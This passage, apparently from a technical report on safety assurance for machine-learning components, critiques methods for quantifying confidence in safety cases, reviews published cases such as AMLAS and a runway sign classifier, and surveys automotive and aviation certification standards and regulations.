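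A Bayesian network produced another implausible result. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, the confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method used a questionnaire to assess a hazard log, the record of known hazards. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get top marks because one checked the other's work and the company had kept records of their training.

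Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to modify. A counterexample proves that a method can fail but doesn't show how often it does. Supporters could object that sensible assessors would choose different weights. Graydon and Holloway reply that they kept the weights from the original examples and that the papers contain no other guidance on choosing them. They object that nobody has shown the methods to be reliable enough for decisions about releasing safety-critical systems. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

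### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that their new method avoids these counterexamples. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound and whether anyone can defeat it. Only then do they calculate confidence, using a formula that depends on how the subclaims support the main claim, so three subclaims with confidence values of 90%, 85% and 80% can give very different results.

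| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average weighted by risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | 0.87 |
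| All address the same doubts | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. The judgement about how the subclaims are related can therefore matter more than the confidence in any one of them. The method does require assessors to state that judgement, so a reviewer can challenge it.

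Weighting by risk solves the problem with merged hazards, because splitting a hazard in two also divides its weight and leaves the average the same. But an average can still hide weak evidence. If twenty of 21 equally weighted hazards are at 90% and one is at 5%, the average is 86%. If the main claim is that the engineers have controlled every hazard, its probability cannot exceed 5%. The average is meaningful only for a different claim, that the system will handle whichever hazard occurs. To reject such an argument, Assurance 2.0 therefore relies on the earlier logical check, which requires every subclaim to be true.

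In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing provides 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis provides 90%. Together they give 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent, so the formula multiplies 99.5% by 90% and returns 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Doubt about independence should remove the benefit of the second method without reducing confidence in the test.

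Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation only as an additional tool, for example to find the weakest part of an argument or decide where more evidence would be worth gathering. They add that avoiding numbers can be dangerous, as can relying on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers took "fair chance" to mean different things. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in the cold.

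*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also uses Assurance 2.0 mainly for comparisons. It reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable absolute probability for a whole safety case. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

### How far assessors agree

If two competent assessors calculate very different values from the same file, the result depends more on the assessor than on the evidence. There is little research on this. Only two of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined came with an empirical assessment, and neither assessment directly measured agreement between people.

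In an experiment on one method for calculating confidence, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate conclusions on a five-point scale and to rate them again later. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Ratings by two people would probably differ at least as much, since people also have different standards. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by about 0.7 to 1.1 points. It therefore matched the students' ratings about as closely as their own repeat ratings did, but Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. The students' judgements may also have been wrong.

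The other assessment was a survey of 21 safety experts. After a presentation of the method, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and 8 were neutral. None had data on its accuracy, so the survey measured how convincing they found the method.

Graydon and Holloway propose giving several assessors the same argument and checking whether their results are similar. Researchers should also test whether different acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar confidence, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents. The last test is difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

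Agreement also has little value if decision-makers do not understand the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decision-makers show that they can explain a safety case, challenge it and predict how the system will behave. The researchers designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

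The braking manufacturer could run its own small agreement test by having two groups assess the file separately before they discuss it. Suppose one group is 90% confident that the recordings represent customers' streets and the other only 60%. Averaging these to 75% would hide the disagreement. Asking the second group for its reasons might reveal a defeater the first group overlooked, such as a market where it often snows.

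## Published safety cases for particular components

Researchers have published methods for building safety cases for learned components, as well as complete or partial cases for particular systems. The braking manufacturer can use these to structure its safety argument, and can compare its braking file with them to find missing steps. But the published cases can contain gaps too, which the manufacturer should not copy.

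### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a component's safety case while engineers develop the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a template for one part of the safety case with blanks for the component's details.

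| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it adds to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements allocated to it | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment. |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | The targets capture the intent of the safety requirements. |
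| 3. Data | Separate datasets for development, internal tests and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. |
| 4. Learning | A candidate model and a log of design decisions | The type of model and the training are appropriate, and the model passes the internal tests. |
| 5. Verification | Tests on unseen data and, where possible, formal proofs | The model meets its targets on inputs that played no part in development. |
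| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a monitoring plan | The requirements still hold on the real hardware and in service. |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that a model fails in fog, for example, the team may have to revise the robustness targets and collect more data.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. A team would begin with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver. It would then consider how many signs the car passes, how many images it takes of each and how much distance it needs to stop. The example states three resulting requirements without showing the calculation:

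- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must report a stop sign where there is none in fewer than 1% of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first two requirements are rates per image and, like the pedestrian detector's per-image recall, do not measure how often the car would make a mistake. A detector that missed 1 sign in 20 completely could still meet the first requirement if it found all the others in every image. At ten images per second, the second requirement would allow a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the braking software has to combine several images.

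In stage 2, the example replaces the three requirements with a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are false and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that the target is strict enough to satisfy all three requirements. A target of 0.90 would not be strict enough, because a detector that made no false reports but found signs in only 90% of images could reach it. In stage 4, the example avoids this problem by testing candidate models directly against the original requirements.

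The target must also hold across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels allow 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data for each one that can occur. If all of them could occur, showing 95% recall in each with 95% confidence would take at least 59 independent images per combination with no misses, or about 102,000 images in total.

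The data in the example do not fully match the intended use, because the images were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's, and the car will drive in Britain. The team removes irrelevant German signs, argues that the two cameras are comparable, and adds synthetic images because too few of the original images show heavy rain. These decisions are reasonable, but each adds an assertion that the safety case has to justify.

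AMLAS also calls for verification data that over-represent difficult situations. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but to estimate the error rate on the road, the team would have to reweight the results by the operational profile or collect a second, representative test set.

For fog, the example combines tests with a formal proof. A program adds simulated fog of increasing density to the verification images and determines the density at which the detector stops meeting its target. The robustness claim holds only if real fog stays below that density, so someone has to relate the simulated scale to conditions on the road. In stage 6, the team reruns its verification tests on the car's computer, because the software there stores the network's parameters less precisely.

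### A claim limited to a simulator

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system with a learned pedestrian detector, and argued that the system was safe within a simulator. According to Paterson and colleagues, Borg's team stressed the importance of the operating context, the safety requirements, and returning to earlier stages as results came in. Paterson and colleagues regard the study as an independent and critical evaluation of their method, AMLAS.

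Limiting the claim to a simulator makes the argument easier to complete. Testers know where every simulated pedestrian is and can set how often each situation occurs. They can therefore draw encounters at random from the exact profile the claim covers, which nobody can do for town traffic. To apply such a safety case to customers' cars, the braking manufacturer would also need evidence that the detector makes similar errors on simulated and real pedestrians.

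### Two networks for runway signs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a system that recognises airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The system is meant to warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. They argue that it meets design assurance level C, a middle level of rigour in aviation. Their earlier version, which had a single network and a less critical function, met only the lower level D.

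The new version runs two networks side by side and compares their results in a simple monitor. If the networks classify the sign differently or their bounding boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. A wrong output can then pass only if both networks make a similar error, and on this basis each network has to meet only level D.

The argument depends on the two networks failing in different situations. One uses the YOLOv2 design and the other Faster R-CNN, and different people programmed them in different languages. They were also trained on separate images, produced with the flight simulators FlightGear and X-Plane. But both image sets follow the same written data requirements, so a condition missing from those requirements could be missing from both.

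As an invented example, suppose each network misses 1 sign in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss 1 sign in a million. If each network also misses a tenth of the signs the other misses, both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the two networks' boxes agree, but not how often both networks are wrong together, which the architecture depends on.

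The monitor's threshold was chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The monitor accepts two boxes if their overlap is at least 32% of the total area they cover. Two identical boxes would pass with one shifted sideways by half its width. According to the curve fitted to the test results, about 2% of box pairs overlap less than the threshold requires. (The published standard deviation of 0.54 is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1, and the fitted curve implies 0.15.) The threshold limits how often the monitor rejects an output, but not how many accepted outputs are wrong. A rejection leaves the crew without a warning, so they need to notice it and watch for signs themselves.

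The compliance analysis covers 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. Dmitriev and colleagues count 14 as met directly, 4 as covered by tests of the networks instead of the final program, and 5 as justified by the architecture. Those 5 include tracing each part of the design to a requirement and showing that tests have exercised the whole program. Both are routine for ordinary software but have no useful equivalent for a network's parameters. In the detailed list, however, the architecture is the reason for only 4 of the 5. The fifth is an analysis of how parts of the program exchange data and control each other. Dmitriev and colleagues write that conventional methods would work for it, but they did not include it in the study.

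The study also introduces a tool that links every image to the data requirements it fulfils. The published overview contains 552 images, of which 48 show snow. Even if those 48 images were independent and the system made no errors on them, its error rate in snow could still be 6%. The counts for the four types of weather add up to only 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather label. An assessor can see such gaps in the overview but would hardly notice them in a folder of images.

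The data requirements cover distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. At 10 metres per second, an aircraft crosses that range in 0.6 seconds, so a complete case would need to show that a warning within it leaves enough time to stop. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the camera to conventional certification. Their plans for further work include the statistical quality of the data, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

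### Predicting the error of a position estimate

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) expresses assurance as the probability that a stated property holds. In its example, an unmanned aircraft taxis by itself, and a network estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. To stay on the runway, the aircraft must keep within a set distance of the centreline.

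A second model, called a Gaussian process, predicts how wrong the network's estimate is for each image. It compares the new image with images for which the error is known, using features that the network itself has calculated. The predicted error $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$\mu=k^\top K^{-1}e,\qquad \sigma^2=k_0-k^\top K^{-1}k$$

where $e$ contains the known errors, $K$ the similarities among the known images, and $k$ their similarities to the new one. The constant $k_0$ is the variance the model assumes when it has no relevant examples. If the new image resembles none of the known ones, $k$ is close to zero, so the predicted error returns to zero and the uncertainty rises to its maximum.

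The probability that the error is at most $b$ in either direction is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-b-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With an invented limit of 1 metre, a predicted error of 0.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the probability is 96%. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.8 metres, it falls to 76%.

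Asaadi and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. They trained the network on images taken at noon in clear weather, and the Gaussian process on 600 images taken at noon in clear or overcast weather. On other images from these conditions, 68% of the actual errors lay within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. If the predicted normal distribution were correct, these figures would be about 68% and 95%.

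Asaadi and colleagues call this reasonably accurate. That is true for typical errors, but 9% of errors fell outside the wider range instead of the expected 5%, and a safety claim depends on these large errors. On one clear-weather run, the uncertainty was high for about the first 350 of 1,200 images, and some errors fell outside the predicted range. The researchers suspect that the 600 examples did not cover that part of the run well enough.

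The predicted uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and at 6 p.m., so it could serve as a warning that conditions have changed. However, it cannot exceed the maximum set by $k_0$, so actual errors in dense fog could be much larger than it indicates. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method, like distance-based scores, has the weakness of depending on the network's own features.

The example has no accuracy requirement, so the study reports distributions of errors but no probability that the network is accurate enough. It also doesn't show how to extend the results for single images to a whole taxi run. That depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, as with the pedestrian detector, and on the steering, which may tolerate a single large error but go off the edge in response to a small persistent one.

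Paterson and colleagues describe a framework by Denney and Pai that addresses part of this gap. It defines indicators to monitor during taxiing and specifies how the aircraft should recover when they show a problem.

### Reliability from small cells

A further approach aims to calculate a failure rate for the component as a whole. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. Their method has four steps:

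1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Use operational data to estimate the probability $Op_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and calculate the share $\lambda_i$ that the classifier gets wrong.
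4. Combine the results, together with their uncertainties, into the overall probability of error:

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The formula resembles the acceptance condition at the start, but uses cells instead of single inputs.

Images have far too many possible cells for this. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and splitting each into just two ranges would give $2^{196{,}608}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers and tested a limited number of small regions around images. They compared the results with ordinary test errors on artificial points in a square, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Some networks had adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke errors.

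| Data and training | Ordinary test error | Estimated error per random input |
|---|---|---|
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

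The method assumes that its data follow the operational profile. If the test examples do too, the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability, so the two columns should be similar. For the sparse points, however, the new estimate is about a tenth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the low values for these points to the networks' robustness against small changes.

Another likely cause is how the method handles cells without labelled examples. It takes the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell appears to make no errors there. Sparse data leave more cells without labels, and the gap between the columns is largest for the sparse points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label examples there.

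For ordinary training on photographs, the estimate is much higher than the test error because the method adds random changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range to every pixel. The network is sensitive to such changes, but a real camera may not produce them. After adversarial training, the estimate is below the test error despite the added noise, possibly because most of the regions surround training images, which this network almost always classifies correctly. The digit estimates, for instance, used 70,000 regions, the size of the whole collection including its 60,000 training images.

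The published confidence limits also need checking. For the main example with points, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.490%, barely above the estimate of 0.489%. The method's formula gives this limit only if the values labelled as variances are really standard deviations. If the label is correct, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Dong and colleagues apply the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks. Its detector distinguishes six kinds of object. They use a structured hazard analysis to identify how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment, and a fault tree to connect that error with other causes. The tree could be used to derive a limit for the detector from an accepted accident rate, but they do not set such a rate. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the standard and note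 that the necessary data may be lacking.

The study presents the vehicle's estimated failure probabilities only as curves. These indicate that adversarial training made the detector more reliable, although its mean average precision on test images fell from 0.917 to 0.854. On a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced this measure from 0.988 to 0.801 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. The robot's curves suggest that the loss of accuracy may have outweighed the gain in robustness.

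The safety argument covers only object classification and leaves the objects' location, the timing of detection, and tracking for later. Dong and colleagues also list problems they consider unsolved, including how to learn an operational profile from sparse data and how to label new inputs correctly. A braking team could use the method to look for weak regions, but until those problems are solved, it should not enter the resulting $\lambda$ in its safety case as the detector's miss rate.

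### Simple settings and recurring gaps

The experiments avoid many of the difficulties of town traffic. The runway system has to read signs from a few metres away, and the underwater detector recognises six objects. Simulators also provide correct labels and any weather the developers want. The developers know the resulting profile exactly, but they chose it themselves, and it may differ from conditions at a real airport or wind farm.

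The runway, taxiing and underwater studies also do not derive an acceptable error rate from an acceptable level of harm. The runway system has a target for availability but none for undetected errors, the taxiing network has no accuracy requirement, and the underwater vehicle has no accepted accident rate. Without these figures, an assessor can judge whether the evidence is relevant but not whether it is sufficient.

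Much of the unfinished work concerns the same questions, such as whether the data represent actual use and what happens in untested conditions. These questions remain open under AMLAS too. Paterson and colleagues still consider it unresolved how to define precise safety metrics for learned components, justify the data criteria on safety grounds and check that the evidence remains valid in service.

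A published safety case can show that it is possible to build an argument of a certain form for a particular component, and it lets outsiders check that argument for errors. It is much weaker evidence that the component is safe, partly because the people who developed the component may also have assessed it. Dmitriev's team, for example, built the runway system, designed its tests and assessed its compliance. Teams whose arguments failed may also be less likely to publish them.

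Even a careful safety case can omit a hazard that appears only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that applied AMLAS to an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. The system could correctly recognise cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the team did not identify until deployment. The team then had to revise its original analysis.

The braking manufacturer can therefore reuse the structure of a published case but has to supply its own evidence. If it adopts the runway system's two-network design, it must measure how often both networks miss the same pedestrian.

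## What standards and certifying authorities accept as evidence

In Europe, an authority has to approve a car model before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator investigates afterwards. Aircraft need an authority's approval in both places. In each case, manufacturers and assessors rely on standards for what a safety file should contain. Most of the published safety cases did not define an acceptable error rate for the learned component, and the standards rarely provide one.

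### Road vehicles

Four documents matter most for a learned component in a car. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO 26262 as the baseline for hazards caused by malfunctions. The other three cover performance limits, AI components and autonomous products.

| Document | Main demand | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating sets the rigour of development. | Only for random hardware failures, such as fewer than $10^{-8}$ per hour at the highest level |
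| ISO 21448 (2022) | The risk left by the function's performance limits is acceptable, including under triggering conditions. | The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and derives its own targets. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A safety argument supports the AI component and its data. | They follow from the vehicle's safety requirements. |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A safety case covers a long list of topics, and indicators check it in service. | No pass mark |

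ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a number. Its validation target is a value that the manufacturer uses to argue that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion. For parts of the vehicle, such as a detector, the standard refers to "performance targets", a term that Patel and Jung point out it never defines. They add that its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not specify what holds in another. A manufacturer with good test results from a dry city must still examine rain as a triggering condition, but the standard provides no rule for applying those results to a wet city.

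When a component meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to identify the limitation and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. If a pedestrian detector fails in fog at dusk, the developers of the braking function can add a radar or switch the function off in fog. The rule is practical for known weaknesses, but it does not help with those that no one has found.

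On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted international rules for driverless cars in two versions (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the June text (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, but takes effect there only through national law.

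GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposed technical regulation requires. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and write a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task. After release, it must monitor the cars and report on them. There is no single performance figure that a car has to reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted of the January draft. The manufacturer has to show that the risk is not unreasonable, so much depends on how each authority understands that word. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, described them as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. (They would not cover the braking example, where a person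 drives.)

### Failure rates and assurance levels in aviation

For large passenger aircraft, European and American guidance sets numerical limits on the average probability of each failure condition, meaning a failure with a particular effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The worse the effect, the lower the limit and the higher the design assurance level of the software and electronics involved.

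Suppose a learned runway detector guides an aircraft's landing, every flight lasts two hours, and a single wrong position causes the effect in question. A limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour then allows $2\times10^{-9}$ errors per landing. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 1.5 billion independent landings without an error. The last column repeats the calculation for each level.

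| Worst effect | Level | Limit per flight hour | Error-free landings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | $10^{-9}$ | 1.5 billion |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | $10^{-7}$ | 15 million |
| Major, with a significant extra burden on the crew | C | $10^{-5}$ | 150,000 |
| Minor | D | $10^{-3}$ | 1,500 |

The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so the test for level A would need almost 40 years of landings worldwide. A team whose detector made no errors on 10,000 independent recorded landings, a far better result than any in the runway studies, could claim an error rate of at most 3 in 10,000. That is 150,000 times the tolerable rate at level A. The gap is wider still because the limit also covers every other part that can cause the same failure.

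Nobody runs such tests for conventional software either. The limits apply to the failure condition as a whole, and engineers use them to calculate how often worn or broken hardware may cause it. For the software, authorities rely on the rigour of the development process, so a level A rating does not mean anyone has measured a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

That process includes tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the program the tests exercise, but neither works for a neural network's parameters, such as those of the runway sign classifier. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aircraft and equipment makers, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test image can achieve 100% coverage, so the measure no longer reveals untested behaviour. A learned component therefore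 lacks the evidence that allows authorities to accept ordinary software without a measured failure rate.

The required level depends on what the aircraft does with the output. The runway sign classifier needs only level C to brake or warn the crew, but according to Dmitriev and colleagues, it would need level A or B to help steer an aircraft that taxis by itself.

### EASA's objectives for learned components

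EASA has published its expectations in concept papers since 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. It states that it is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. Until binding rules exist, EASA can make the paper's objectives part of an individual certification project.

The central idea is learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence in the component. EASA adds a second V, covering data, training and model verification, to the usual V-shaped sequence that runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing.

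Objective LM-04, one of several that directly concern uncertainty, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds but does not set a required value for them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine extensive tests on difficult data with theoretical analysis. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, has looked for practical ways to provide such bounds.

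Other objectives concern the completeness of data and tests. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), objectives DM-08 and LM-16 require evidence that no safety gaps exist within the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small blocks, each covering a range of every parameter, and checking the data and the model's stability in each block. Eight parameters with five ranges each already produce 390,625 blocks. Even full coverage would show only that the team has tested every combination of ranges for the parameters it listed.

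The concept paper also lists the sources of uncertainty particular to machine learning among the challenges it is meant to address. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* had already made uncertainty estimation and the detection of unfamiliar inputs part of the safety assessment. Neither document prescribes an estimator or a threshold, so the applicant still has to show that its monitor catches enough errors.

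On 10 November 2025, EASA began to turn the guidance into rules with its proposal NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on the main points:

- Organisations must define an operational domain for each system and show that the training, validation and test data represent it.
- They must set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records.
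- The specifications address uncertain outputs, changes in performance over time, and behaviour when a system meets data from outside its domain.
- A certified system may not continue learning in operation, and developers have to introduce updates through a controlled process.

EASA's first AI proposal is general, and the agency planned a second to connect it with existing aviation rules. The second was planned for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with a remote human or no human (EASA, 2026).

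These steps extend the guidance to more independent systems but do not allow more critical ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept learned components only where they contain no level A or B items. The reasons are limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The limit also falls at the point in the table where testing becomes infeasible, between 150,000 and 15 million landings.

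### The unfinished aviation standard

Applicants usually show that they comply with aviation rules by following an industry standard that the authorities recognise. The intended standard for learned components is ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983. A joint working group of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been developing it since 2019. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), authorities are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance.

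Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the standard was planned for publication in mid-2026. On 2 October 2026, EUROCAE's page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The first release is to cover only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Neither the standard nor EASA therefore yet provides a route for those two levels.

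The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a function that uses a small neural network, in place of a slower algorithm, to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the function needed only level D assurance. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, its data and its training, along with test results. The FAA then approved a paper explaining how this evidence could satisfy its existing rules. This establishes a method for a function whose errors have minor effects, but it provides little guidance on certifying a network that has to find the runway.

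### Rules across industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions of all kinds, including those in factory machinery. It sorts applications into three classes by what the AI does and how far existing safety methods can deal with the technology. Existing standards are enough for the first class. For the second, they leave gaps that additional measures can close, and for the third, no known measures are sufficient. A pedestrian detector would belong in the second class at best. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements, and nobody can claim compliance with it. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples.

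Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, but the article sets no minimum level. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

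The article applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. Under the Act, lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries. EASA (2026) presents NPA 2025-07 as its response under Article 108 of the Act. The braking manufacturer can therefore expect any such duty to come from vehicle rules.

### Meeting a rate that tests cannot show

Authorities can approve a system whose learned component does not meet the aircraft's limit alone, for example if other components catch its errors. In the landing example, 10,000 landings without an error support an error rate of 3 in 10,000. To reach $2\times10^{-9}$, the rest of the system must let through at most 1 in 150,000 of those errors. A radio beam or satellite navigation might support that figure, provided that it does not fail in the same situations as the camera.

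Adding a second network helps less. If two networks each made 3 errors in 10,000 landings, independently of each other, both would be wrong in 9 of 100 million landings. That rate is 45 times the limit for level A but well within the level C limit of 2 in 100,000. If they shared a tenth of their errors, as in the earlier example with runway signs, both would be wrong in 3 of 100,000 landings, which exceeds even the level C limit.

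EASA also restricts the credit applicants can take for architecture. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a learned component does not get a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant copying the runway sign classifier, which has two level D networks in a level C system, would have to demonstrate independence to justify the lower level.

The second way is to limit the component's use, keeping it away from conditions where its evidence is weak or decisions where an error would be severe. In a notice, Britain's military aviation regulator recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed and operate within a defined domain, and notes that system design can make a component less critical (MAA, 2025). The Collins function does this by leaving the decision to the pilot. Relying on a person in this way is a weaker safeguard when people have little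 time or attention to spare, as the operator in Tempe showed.

The third way is monitoring after release, which both the UN rules and NPA 2025-07 require. Its value depends on how rare the failure is. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 major failures a year at the level C limit, so operators would soon notice if the true rate were twice as high. At the level A limit, the fleet would have about one catastrophic failure every 333 years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times the limit, the fleet would have a 74% chance of going a year without one. For such failures, operators have to watch for precursors, such as disagreement between the detector and the navigation system, and then argue that these are linked to catastrophic failures.

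### Process requirements and numerical targets

Critics of process-based rules object that a team can follow every step and still produce a poor model. The FAA has this concern about ED-324, because the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished one performs. It has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
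- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises AI regulation in general for lacking verifiable risk thresholds. By contrast, it reports, no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the aviation standard DO-178. The comparison partly undermines the criticism, because DO-178 sets no failure rate for software and relies on process instead. The crash record is evidence that a strict process can work when engineers can write down what a program must do.

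The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A learned component is weakest in its requirements, because data stand in for most of its specification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the related criticism that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 contains a criterion for when the document governing an AI system is structurally complete.

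The opposing view is that a failure rate for a learned component has no definite meaning. The same detector met its requirement in the dry city but failed it in the wet one, so any single failure rate reflects the surroundings as much as the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a whole domain, and gives this as a reason to use formal verification. On this view, requiring a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ for a detector would only encourage teams to choose assumptions that produce that figure.

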